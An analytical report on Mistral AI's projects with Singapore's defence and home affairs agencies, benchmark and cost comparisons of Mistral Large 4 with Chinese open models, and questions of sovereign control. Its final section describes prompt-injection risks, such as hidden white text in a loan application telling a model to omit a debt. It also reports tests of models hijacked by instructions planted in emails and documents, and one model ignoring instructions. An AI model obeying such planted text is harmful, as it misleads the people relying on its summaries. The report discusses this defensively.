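Mistral's scientists worked directly with staff at Singapore's defence and home affairs agencies, so these projects are the best available test of its hands-on method. The projects have produced at least three custom models, and public safety officers use at least one of them in a chatbot. None of the partners has published how much time or money the models save. Mistral's agreements with Singaporean companies are at an earlier stage.

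### The defence ministry and DSO

Geoff Soon told Ang that the first email from Singapore's Ministry of Defence to Mistral went to spam, and that someone then phoned to ask the company to look at it. He remembers Mistral as a 20-person company founded six months earlier, which would put the email around October 2023. Ang dates the relationship to 2024, which fits Soon's account if the ministry wrote in late 2023 and the two sides began working together early in 2024.

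Mistral and Singapore's defence ministry made their first public agreement in March 2025, according to *Singapore’s Defence Ministry Partners with France’s Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025), two months after Mistral opened its first Singapore office. The other parties were DSO National Laboratories and the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which develops and buys technology for the armed forces. They planned to fine-tune Mistral's models and develop a new one to help commanders with work such as mission planning. The announcement in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter calls it critical that the models can run on networks separated from the internet.

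The new model was to be a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few of many smaller networks, called experts, for each token. This is the usual way to build a model with far fewer active parameters than total parameters. DSO has more than 1,800 engineers and scientists and had trained its own language models for years, but unlike Mistral, it had not trained this type on a large scale.

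Hai Leong Chieu, who leads DSO's language-model research, says in Mistral AI's *Building sovereign defense AI* that published research "often lags behind what actually works in practice". He says Mistral gave his team direct access to knowledge that hadn't been published. The two teams worked in a shared development environment, and some of the language data came through AI Singapore. Few local technology companies could have offered the same help, so the project supports Soon's argument that Mistral has scarce skills.

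The model's quality is harder to judge. Mistral AI reports "leading performance in its class" on tests of Southeast Asian languages and says that the model met DSO's threshold for operational use. It doesn't disclose the tests, the scores, the competing models or the model's size. It also doesn't say that soldiers use the model, a step that would come after meeting the threshold. Military secrecy may explain these omissions, but outsiders have only the supplier's claims to rely on. Mistral AI's *MINDEF augments decision support capabilities with Mistral* (2026), published 13 months after the agreement, repeats the original plan and gives no results.

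DSO and Mistral have since started a second phase to build small reasoning models that run on board autonomous machines in the field. DSTA has its own follow-up agreements with Mistral, covering AI agents and models that help drones navigate by combining camera images with written instructions. Mistral AI's *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents* describes both as joint research, so they are still plans and experiments.

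The defence agencies also remain free to use other suppliers. DSTA told Malay Mail (2025) that Gaia, an AI assistant it built, lets it "swop between different LLMs" and use the one that best suits each task. If DSTA builds its other systems the same way, Mistral will have to keep competing for each use.

### HTX's agreements with Mistral

HTX, the home affairs ministry's technology agency, has disclosed much more. It serves the police, civil defence, immigration and prison services, which Singapore calls the Home Team. Mistral and HTX began training models together in March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026). They signed their first announced contract two months later.

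| Date | Agreement | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Contract with Mistral and Microsoft | Fine-tune Mistral's models, build HTX's own Phoenix models, install Mistral's platform |
| November 2025 | Memorandum of understanding | Research on robots, video analysis, cybersecurity and fire safety |
| April 2026 | Master agreement | Continue the work on robots, video and cybersecurity; Mistral supplies infrastructure, a developer toolkit and training |

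The Phoenix models came out of the first agreement. The memorandum was mostly a list of aims. In *HTX expands partnership with Mistral AI*, Lim (2025) mentions robots that can fetch objects in unmapped places, video systems that follow a person across cameras, and software that checks architects' plans against fire rules. Mistral says it has since trained further models for robots, video and cybersecurity, but gives neither their names nor test results.

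According to Mistral, HTX chose it for its technical skill, its openness and its belief in sovereign AI. Mistral was open in that it was willing to hand over model weights, share its methods and install everything on HTX's own servers, called NGINE.

HTX also uses more than one supplier. Under the same May 2025 contract, Microsoft agreed to help fine-tune its small Phi-4-multimodal model for HTX (Microsoft, 2025). The next day, HTX signed a memorandum with Google Cloud, according to GovInsider's *HTX signs deals with tech leaders to bolster AI and GenAI capabilities*. HTX keeps sensitive work on its own machines and uses commercial clouds for the rest (Giam, 2026, *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact*).

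### How HTX and Mistral trained Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium

The first model, Phoenix 1.0 Small, has 24 billion parameters and handles only text. Its successor, Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, has 123 billion and can also interpret images.

The larger model almost certainly came out in late April 2026. HTX unveiled it at a public safety trade fair on 28 to 30 April (HTX, 2026), and 方 also gives April. IT之家 gives June, probably because HTX published an article about the model on 8 June. That article, *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium* (Giam, 2026), dates the launch to late April.

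*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team continued pre-training Mistral Medium 3.1 on 1 trillion tokens, ten times as many as AI Singapore used for the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4. Text in 12 languages made up 53% of the total. The team trained on most sources about once but repeated Singapore's laws up to four times so that the model would remember them better.

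The team also mixed in some of the base model's original training data, which only Mistral could supply, to keep the new training from erasing what the model had already learned. They kept Mistral's standard tokenizer instead of designing one for Singapore's languages.

The next stage trained the model on 250 billion tokens, mostly from long documents, and extended the amount of text it can consider at once to about 131,000 tokens. The team then fine-tuned the model on about 16 billion tokens, mostly example conversations, with Mistral Large 3 as the teacher for distillation.

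The model then trained on 22 billion tokens, mostly about Singapore. Local annotators rewrote photo captions, changing "playground" to "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground" and "fire engine" to "electric pump ladder". For law and policy, other language models wrote questions and answers based on official documents, and a filter removed answers that the documents didn't support. This stage raised the model's score on a test of Singapore law from 76.7 to 86.4 out of 100.

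In the last stage of training, a separate model compared pairs of Phoenix's answers, and Phoenix was trained to favour the better one in each pair. This was partly to stop answers that never ended, which fell to 3.8% of all answers.

Checks partway through training, after the example conversations, showed the most improvement in English-to-Tamil translation, which scored 36.8 on a standard quality scale, up from 27.7 for unmodified Mistral Medium 3.1. General knowledge had barely changed, at 86.4 against 86.0, while the score on a test of mathematics with pictures had fallen from 73.8 to 66.1. AI Singapore saw the same pattern with SEA-LION.

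### How Phoenix compares with Qwen

Ray and colleagues compared Phoenix with several open-weight models, including two Chinese ones of similar total size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 (122 billion parameters) and Zhipu's GLM-4.5V (106 billion). The table shows 11 of their 20 tests, with scores out of 100.

| Test | Phoenix | Qwen 3.5 | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore law | 86.4 | 61.4 | 48.8 |
| Singapore government | 92.7 | 80.1 | 70.2 |
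| Images of Singapore | 75.1 | 64.3 | 51.0 |
| Home Team knowledge | 90.8 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| Reading in Malay | 92.7 | 91.5 | 87.3 |
| Reading in Tamil | 84.5 | 82.8 | 74.1 |
| Reading in Chinese | 93.3 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.5 | 87.7 | 79.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 86.6 | 62.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 50.0 | 95.6 | 62.1 |
| Programming (LiveCode) | 32.4 | 42.8 | 34.2 |

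Phoenix beats Qwen, an open model of the same size, on all four tests about Singapore, by 25 points in law but only 4 in Home Team knowledge. It trails Qwen on 14 of the 16 general and language tests, narrowly on some and by very wide margins in science and mathematics. These scores don't support Giam's claim that Phoenix solves complex general problems at a level comparable to leading systems worldwide.

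HTX wrote the four Singapore tests and chose the training data. It removed training passages that overlapped with the test questions, which prevents simple copying, but the training and the tests still focus on the same subjects. So the tests show that Phoenix learned what HTX wanted it to learn, though they may exaggerate its lead on other tasks about Singapore.

Ray and colleagues also made every model answer from memory, because HTX runs Phoenix air-gapped, with no web search. But an air-gapped network can hold a searchable copy of Singapore's laws, and HTX's own chatbot already searches officers' files and cites them. Qwen might do much better in law if it could look up the relevant section first. When asked to reproduce laws word for word, Phoenix scored only 0.62 out of 1 for overlap with the real text, although the other models did worse. An officer who needs the exact wording should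 still look it up.

A fairer comparison for a buyer would train Qwen 3.5 on the same trillion tokens and the same material about Singapore, then repeat the tests. Nobody has reported doing this. Phoenix's lead over a Qwen model without that training therefore shows that local training works, but not whether a Mistral model was the best base for it.

Phoenix also needs more computing power than Qwen 3.5. It appears to use all 123 billion of its parameters for every token, while Qwen 3.5 uses 10 billion, so each token takes about 12 times as many operations. HTX needs at least two of Nvidia's B200 chips to hold the model and prefers to use four. Four chips can serve 64 people at once, with each person receiving about 45 tokens per second.

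### What officers do with it

By early June, about six weeks after its launch, Phoenix-VL had processed "millions of tokens" in the Home Team's chatbot, Teammate, according to Giam. HTX's developers had also called it thousands of times from their own programs. So the model is in regular use, a stage that Marjorie Janiewicz says customers of Chinese models often fail to reach.

Use was low, though. With 64 people connected, HTX's four-chip setup produces about 2,900 tokens per second, so even nine million tokens would take it less than an hour. HTX has not published a later figure, and use may have grown a lot since June.

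HTX's own staff built Teammate. They opened it to all Home Team officers in January 2026, three months before Phoenix-VL came out, so it must have first run on another model, possibly Phoenix 1.0 Small. Officers use it to draft documents, summarise files and build their own simple chatbots (Yap, 2026, *HTX launches Home Team AI Suite to boost AI adoption*). HTX tells them to treat Phoenix's output as a draft that a person must check.

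Ang Chee Wee, HTX's chief AI officer, says in Mistral's case study that the partnership has "greatly enhanced the productivity" of public safety officers, but he gives no figure. Yap reports that Paperwork, a tool launched alongside Teammate, cuts the time needed to process purchase requests by up to 30%, without saying which model Paperwork uses. A count of hours saved on police reports, for instance, would be much better evidence for Mistral than either statement.

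### Robots and Robostral Navigate

Robots are the part of the partnership furthest from everyday use. HTX wants humanoid robots that can take over dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, and planned to open a development centre for them in September 2026. Its memorandum with Mistral covers robots that navigate unfamiliar city streets.

Mistral's Robostral Navigate serves much the same purpose. It has 8 billion parameters, according to 方, so at two bytes each it takes up 16 gigabytes, small enough for a computer carried by a robot. Le Monde Informatique reports that the work with DSO and HTX contributed to Mistral's specialised models but doesn't mention Robostral among them. Robostral could therefore suit HTX's robots and DSTA's drones, though neither agency has announced using it.

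### Singtel, NCS and ST Engineering

Mistral's agreements with companies in Singapore are less advanced. By early May 2026 it had signed memoranda of understanding with Singtel, NCS and ST Engineering (Mitchell, 2026, *Mistral AI deepens Singapore push with HTX & Singtel*). Such memoranda usually record what the parties hope to do and don't oblige anyone to buy anything.

Singtel's RE:AI, which rents out AI computing, plans to develop applications with Mistral for banks, hospitals, defence and government offices. The two companies "aspire to" set up a joint engineering centre to build and test systems with customers, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Mistral AI revs up expansion in Singapore with local partners*. If the centre opens, it would address two of Mistral's weaknesses in the region, because RE:AI could run Mistral's models for customers that must keep their data in Singapore,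 and its engineers could share work that Mistral has too few people to do alone.

NCS would install Mistral's models for clients in health care, transport and telecommunications. This introduces Mistral to those clients but does not guarantee that they will choose its models. NCS also offers Qwen, so clients can compare the two.

The plan with ST Engineering, a defence and engineering group, is the most specific of the three. The two companies had already worked together, and they now intend to add Mistral's fact-checking software to AGIL Trust, which detects deepfakes and misinformation for public security agencies. AGIL Trust could then check the claims made in a suspicious video as well as the images.

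### Who chose Mistral, and over whom?

The customers and partners in these announcements are all public bodies or companies close to the state. Temasek, the state investor, is the largest shareholder in both Singtel and ST Engineering, and Singtel owns NCS. Mistral has done well with a government that has money, wants its own models and contacted Mistral before it was widely known. That success is weak evidence of how Mistral would do with private customers elsewhere in the region, such as a bank in Manila.

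HTX and DSO are also unusual because they already had strong technical teams. HTX employs nearly 300 AI scientists and engineers, and 19 of its staff are listed as core contributors to Phoenix-VL, along with eight from Mistral. Both agencies wanted to learn how to train advanced models themselves, and Mistral taught them. Janiewicz's sales argument, however, is for customers that can't get a downloaded model to work. The Singapore projects show that Mistral can help experts, but they don't show whether it can do the whole job for a bank with few engineers.

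The number of contributors, eight, also suggests that a project like this takes more people than the three to five assumed earlier for an ordinary one. If every customer needed eight, 140 engineers and scientists could handle only 17 projects at a time. But some of the eight may have worked on Phoenix only part-time, and most customers will want something much simpler than a new 123-billion-parameter model.

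It is also unclear whether Mistral beat a Chinese competitor for any of this work. HTX and DSO did not mention a Chinese alternative when explaining why they chose Mistral, and the other suppliers HTX signed with in the same week, Microsoft and Google, are American. Police and military agencies may never have considered a Chinese supplier. Winning work from a less strict public body in Singapore, such as AI Singapore, would be a more relevant success for Mistral.

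Mistral may well have unnamed customers elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Cher reported in September that Mistral was pursuing growth in the region, but named no customers there. The region's best-known user of a Mistral model outside Singapore, Thailand's SCB 10X, replaced it with other models, including Qwen. SCB 10X did the retraining itself, so Mistral had no chance to keep it as a user through the hands-on support it now offers.

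## How do Mistral's models compare with Chinese open models?

Mistral's engineers could install a Chinese model for a customer, but the company would rather sell its own, and users may switch if its models fall behind, as SCB 10X did. Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, is about level with some of the best Chinese open models at programming and behind them on a broader set of tests. Few organisations in Southeast Asia could run it on their own machines, so most would be choosing between Mistral's small models and the smaller versions of Qwen, where Alibaba has the advantage.

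### What Mistral released in October

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, three weeks before it opened the Singapore headquarters. Mistral says the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, puts the active count at 52 billion. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the higher active count includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers at the start and numbers back into tokens at the end.

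Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, the type Mistral taught DSO to train. For each token, it uses 4 of its 128 experts plus one that works on every token. Large 4 therefore does less than half as much calculation per token as HTX's Phoenix, which uses all 123 billion of its parameters, but needs more than eight times as much memory.

The model reads text and images and can process up to a million tokens at once, or about 100 of the bank's loan files. Users choose from three levels of reasoning, and higher levels cost more because they use more tokens. Mistral trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres. Between the preview and the release, it spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software makes successful attempts more likely.

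### A licence that restricts local hosts

A bank can use Large 4 internally without paying Mistral. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model's licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence and lets anyone use, change, retrain and pass on the model, including for business. A company can also sell software that includes Large 4, as long as the model only powers particular functions.

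The exception is for companies that run a "model as a service" business, or whose affiliates do. They need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The licence defines such a business as one that lets outsiders use the model through a hosted service and largely control its input. Cornelißen notes that the boundary is vague for products whose users can type almost any request. A bank that gave its customers a general-purpose chatbot would be wise to ask Mistral first.

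This matters more in Southeast Asia than in Europe. Mistral's regional option did not cover Asia at launch, so a customer that must keep data in Indonesia and has no servers of its own needs an Indonesian host. That host can offer the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4 under the Apache 2.0 licence without asking permission, but it needs Mistral's agreement to offer Large 4. The affiliate rule could also affect Singtel. If Singtel's RE:AI unit sells hosted models, its subsidiary NCS might need a licence even for a product that would not otherwise require one. Mistral has memoranda with both companies and would presumably grant the licence.

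Mistral's terms have become stricter since its previous flagship, Large 3, which it released under Apache 2.0. Some Chinese developers also restrict the use of their models. According to Cornelißen, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement once group revenue reaches 20 million dollars, and very large products must display the model's name. A small local host could therefore find Moonshot's terms easier than Mistral's.

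### Programming tests

Reports on Mistral's Large 4 most often cite two indexes from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), one for how well a model works as a programming agent and one for general ability. On the first, the Coding Agent Index, Large 4 scores 48%, about the same as Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

Mistral published the three results behind the preview's reported score of 49.8% on this index, which matches their average. The preview scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, which tests software engineering; 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests understanding of existing code; and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an agent tasks to complete by typing commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer.

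The finished model got 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point more than GLM-5.3. Mistral attributes the 13-point improvement to the extra training, but the overall index score fell from 49.8% to 48%. If the index still averages the same three tests, the average of the other two must have dropped from about 61% to about 52%. Artificial Analysis tested the preview privately, before it launched its public test setup, so a change in method could explain some or all of the drop. Either way, the Terminal-Bench result alone makes the model's improvement at programming look larger than it was.

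Large 4 looks efficient. Mistral says it uses 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index. For a company that pays per token, this saving can outweigh a small difference in the price per token. A company running the models on its own servers could complete nearly twice as many tasks a day with Large 4 if both models processed tokens at the same speed.

Mistral's claim to lead open models on FrontierCode 2.0 is less convincing. This private test from the AI company Cognition has 132 programming tasks, and an agent passes one if the people who maintain the software would accept its change. Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a difference of about half a task. Artificial Analysis ran the same test in its own setup and got 28% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, which would put DeepSeek well ahead.

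The best evidence for Mistral comes from blind comparisons of models' answers. In one by the company Surge, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's in 64% of cases each, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's in 56%. Maier points out that Mistral commissioned some of the evaluations it cites. Still, hiding the models' names makes it harder for graders to favour the client, and the graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

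### General ability

The Intelligence Index measures a wider range of work. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October 2026, combines nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, programming, science and general questions. The science part includes research-level physics, and the general part penalises models for making up facts.

Large 4 scores 26 on it, six points below GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and four below MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. According to Maier, that places it tenth of the 23 models compared. Mistral acknowledges in its model card that the leading Chinese open models are ahead. The table combines these results with those from Mistral's release post; a dash marks a score that none of Cornelißen, Artificial Analysis or Mistral gives.

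| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0, Mistral's figures | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 41% | 19.7% | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 17.8% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 19.3% | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 21% | 17.3% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | – | 46 |

Some articles give Large 4 a score of 38, which was the preview's result on the previous version of the index. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview trailed open models from Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek on that version. The new version is harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), and 46 on the new one, so Large 4's lower score on the new version doesn't mean that the model got worse.

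Large 4 may do better on office work than its total index score suggests, and office work matters more than physics to a bank that wants loan files summarised. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the preview beat DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier DeepSeek model, on AutomationBench and AA-Briefcase. AutomationBench consists of fairly simple business tasks, while AA-Briefcase includes assignments that would take a person weeks. Versions of these two tests make up most of the index's knowledge-work part. Mistral also reports its own finding that Large 4 is the best open model for finance and law.

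In December 2025, The Decoder found that Mistral Large 3 was roughly level with Qwen and DeepSeek in published tests, but noted that DeepSeek had released a clearly improved model the day before.

### The rivals missing from Mistral's charts

The charts in Mistral's release post include GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor any Qwen model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the more damaging omission. Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October and had promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. Mistral could call Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding with some justification on 29 October, because Kimi's weights were not yet available. A week later, anyone could download Kimi, which scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 41% for Large 4, so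 Mistral's claim was out of date on that test by the time it opened its Singapore office.

The missing Qwen result matters more to buyers in Southeast Asia, where AI Singapore and SCB 10X have both built on Qwen. Mistral had no obvious reason to hide the result, since it reported in October that the preview was ahead of Qwen3.8 Max on the Coding Agent Index. On 27 October, no model with published weights scored above 32 on the general index, so any open Qwen model that Artificial Analysis had tested by then scored at most six points more than Large 4 and may have scored less.

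Mistral's comparison of Large 4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fair. "Flash" is DeepSeek's name for its smaller models, but this one shared first place on the general index among models whose weights were already public.

Mistral's claims are easier to defend when it compares its models only with other Western ones. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West and is offering it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. A buyer that rules out Chinese models can take this as a good reason to choose Mistral, but AI Singapore, for one, has never ruled them out.

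### Southeast Asian languages

In its documentation, Mistral calls Large 4 "natively fluent in 160+ languages". Mistral was more careful in its October announcement, writing that a significant share of the training data was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. English is the only one of those EU languages that is also a major language of Southeast Asia.

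Mistral's language count, like Alibaba's figure of 119 for Qwen, covers the languages in the training data and doesn't measure fluency. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of French and a few million of Burmese could count both, so Mistral's higher number is no reason to expect better Thai or Malay.

The programming and general indexes don't help here either. Artificial Analysis runs Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of knowledge questions in several languages, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists this among the additional tests that don't count towards the general index. A model could therefore lose all its ability in Burmese without lowering its score on that index.

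Results for older Mistral models are not encouraging. None was among the top 20 on SEA-HELM in April 2026, and Mistral Medium 3.1 translated English into Tamil much better after HTX trained it further. Large 4 is newer and much larger, so it may well be better. Its strongest languages in the region are probably Indonesian and Vietnamese, because both have a lot of text online, while Burmese needs the most careful testing.

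A bank can run such a test itself. If it gives each model the same 300 Thai loan files and an analyst accepts 80% of one model's summaries, that figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The bank couldn't tell whether a rival scoring 82% was better, but one scoring 95% clearly would be.

### What it takes to run Large 4

Large 4's weights take up about 1,050 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The software also needs memory for the text it is processing, which can be a lot when employees send long documents. Cornelißen, citing the documentation of SGLang, a program for running language models, reports that the standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips. A compressed version, at about half a byte per parameter, needs four GB300s.

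Kimi K3.1 Pro is even harder to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has around 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up roughly 3,000 gigabytes. A bank or ministry that wants to run a very capable model on its own premises could reasonably accept Large 4's lower scores because Large 4 needs about a third of the memory.

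The 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION model, built on Qwen, is small enough to fit on a single data-centre chip. It takes up a little over 50 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 27 at one byte. A hospital in Penang could buy one machine to run it and have its own technicians look after it. To run Large 4, the hospital would need a specialised server, enough power and cooling for it, and someone who knows how to divide a model among eight chips.

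Large 4's size also makes it harder to adapt. Retraining all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it, because the training software has to store the planned changes as well as the weights. Mistral says it trained Large 4 with the same software it offers customers through Forge, so a large customer could retrain it with Mistral's help, but few others could.

### Mistral's small models against Qwen's

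Most organisations can't run a trillion-parameter model, so small models will matter more to Mistral's reach in the region. Its newest "Small" model, Mistral Small 4 from March 2026, is still fairly large, with 119 billion parameters according to Mistral. At one byte per parameter, it needs 119 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 60 gigabytes and could just run on one 80-gigabyte chip. It can process 256,000 tokens at once, and Mistral (2026) presents it as a single replacement for separate reasoning, image and programming models. Its Apache 2.0 licence has none of the restrictions that Large 4's licence places on hosts.

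Mistral released three smaller Ministral models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, alongside Large 3 in December 2025, according to The Decoder. At one byte per parameter, they need 3 to 14 gigabytes of memory, so the smallest can run on an ordinary laptop.

Alibaba's small Qwen models compete directly with Ministral and also fill the gap between Mistral's 14-billion and 119-billion-parameter models. AI Singapore has built on Qwen models with 4, 8, 27 and 32 billion parameters. The 27-billion model is large enough for demanding office work but small enough to run on a single chip. A company that outgrows Ministral 14B has to move to a model more than eight times as large if it stays with these Mistral families, while a Qwen user can move to one about twice as large.

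The results in the region's languages also favour Qwen. Even the unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B scored higher on SEA-HELM in April than any Mistral model on the leaderboard. It is unclear whether the leaderboard included the Ministral models, but if it did, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 14-billion-parameter Ministral.

Qwen's existing derivatives add to this advantage. A developer in Cebu who wants a small model for Filipino can download a Qwen-based SEA-LION, but they would have to do the regional training themselves if they used Ministral.

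Mistral may be able to catch up. It plans to build specialised models on Large 4, and could also use it as a teacher to train small ones, as AI Singapore did with a larger Qwen model for SEA-LION v4.5. A 30-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way would be more useful to most companies in the region than Large 4, particularly if Mistral's scientists in Singapore supplied the regional data.

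### What a month of use costs

If the bank sends 100,000 loan files a month to a hosted model, at 10,000 tokens each, and gets back a 2,000-token summary of each, it uses 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, so the bank would pay $700 plus $420, or $1,120 a month.

The other Mistral prices below come from ModelIndex.ai's 7 October price list, *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and the price for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Willison. The amounts for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek are estimates that scale the bank's $1,120 by the ratios between the models' average costs per task on the general index. Cornelißen reports those costs as $2.06 for Large 4, $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

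| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | $0.20 | $0.20 | $240 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $270 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | about $330 |
| Mistral Large 4 | $0.70 | $2.10 | $1,120 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | about $2,700 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4,000 |

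So Chinese models are not always cheaper than Mistral's. On these figures, Large 4 costs just over a quarter as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro and less than half as much as GLM-5.3, partly because it seems to use fewer tokens than GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, is cheaper than Large 4 and has better general ability. These estimates are rough because the index includes long programming and research tasks, which require much more reasoning than a loan summary.

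Prices also change quickly. Cornelißen gives list prices of $1.36 and $4.18 for Large 4 when the preview opened, which would have made the monthly bill almost $2,200. Mistral charges a tenth of the normal input price for text the model has recently processed, so an agent that keeps rereading the same documents costs less than the table shows. But if Mistral's tokenizer split Thai into 50% more tokens than a competitor's, the bank would pay about $1,680 for the same Thai files.

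These price differences are small for a customer that needs engineers. Ang found Chinese companies offering AI specialists with doctorates in Singapore $12,500 to $22,750 a month. Choosing DeepSeek over Large 4 would save the bank about $800 a month, or roughly one day of a specialist's pay. Choosing Large 4 over Kimi K3.1 Pro would save $2,880, or three to five days' pay. Ordinary engineers earn less, but even at $6,000 a month, $800 would buy less than three days of work. If Mistral's engineers can get the system running a month sooner, token prices should matter little to the bank.

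At a hundred times the volume, the decision changes because the bank would pay $112,000 a month for Large 4 and about $33,000 for DeepSeek. The difference would cover the salaries of three to six specialists. Few banks summarise 10 million files a month, but a company that runs agents all day for thousands of customers could use that many tokens. Such a company usually has its own engineers, so it needs Mistral's less and has more to gain from a cheaper model.

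A bank that keeps everything on its own servers pays for chips instead of tokens. At a hypothetical $5 per chip-hour, the eight chips needed for Large 4 would cost $28,800 a month, about 26 times the hosted price for the bank's 100,000 files. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen or SEA-LION model would need only one chip, at $3,600 a month. Where the smaller model does the work well enough, the bank would save $25,200 a month, which would pay for at least one of the specialists in Ang's article.

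## Does a European model give a buyer more control than a Chinese one?

A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has the same control over its files and its copy of the model whether the developer is Alibaba or Mistral. The model's origin can still affect how the system behaves, whether the developer releases better versions, and how foreign governments treat the bank for using it. Mistral has no clear advantage in the published tests of behaviour. Its European origin helps it most with public bodies that want to depend on neither China nor the United States.

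### The four kinds of control

Mistral defines sovereign AI as control of data, intelligence, computing and operations. For data, the supplier's nationality matters mainly when the supplier hosts the model. Alibaba can host a customer's files within the region, but where the files are stored doesn't determine who can demand them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities obtain data that American providers hold abroad. A Mistral customer avoids the Chinese law, but the American one still applies if an American company hosts the system.

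As for control over intelligence, the bank can retrain either model and keep the result. Mistral gave DSO and HTX unusual help with retraining, which increases a customer's control, but Alibaba could offer the same help.

A Chinese model may even have an advantage in computing. Chinese and European models both usually run on Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls. The political scientist Zenobia Chan, writing in The Straits Times (2026), points out in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that these controls have pushed Chinese companies to adapt their models to weaker or Chinese-made chips. A bank that lost access to Nvidia chips might therefore find it easier to keep expanding a Chinese system than a French one.

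Control of operations depends on who understands the system. A bank that installs Qwen with its own staff can maintain it without outside help. If Mistral's engineers install a model and leave before the bank's staff have learned the system, the bank owns the weights but still has to call Mistral when something breaks.

### Hijacking and misuse

Some safety tests measure whether a model refuses to help criminals. Others measure whether a criminal can manipulate the model into harming the organisation that runs it, and a bank should care more about those. A borrower could hide a line of white text in a loan application telling the model to leave an unpaid debt out of its summary. If the model follows the instruction, the summary will mislead the analyst.

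In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers of an open model compare it with three Chinese ones, including on 40 tasks with planted instructions. GLM-5.2 refused outright in nine tasks, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in six each, and the developers' own model in only one. A model can also respond safely by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing its work. But even when the developers counted both refusals and other replies that gave an attacker no usable help, Kimi K3 passed only about 38% of the tasks.

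GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It had the model work as an office assistant and hid malicious instructions in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each malicious task and hiding place, it used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system wrote new attacks, the model withstood more attempts than other open models, though fewer than closed American ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, as the bank would.

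The two tests used different tasks and scoring, which probably explains much of the gap. Newer versions may also behave differently. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That would worry a bank whose agents can change records.

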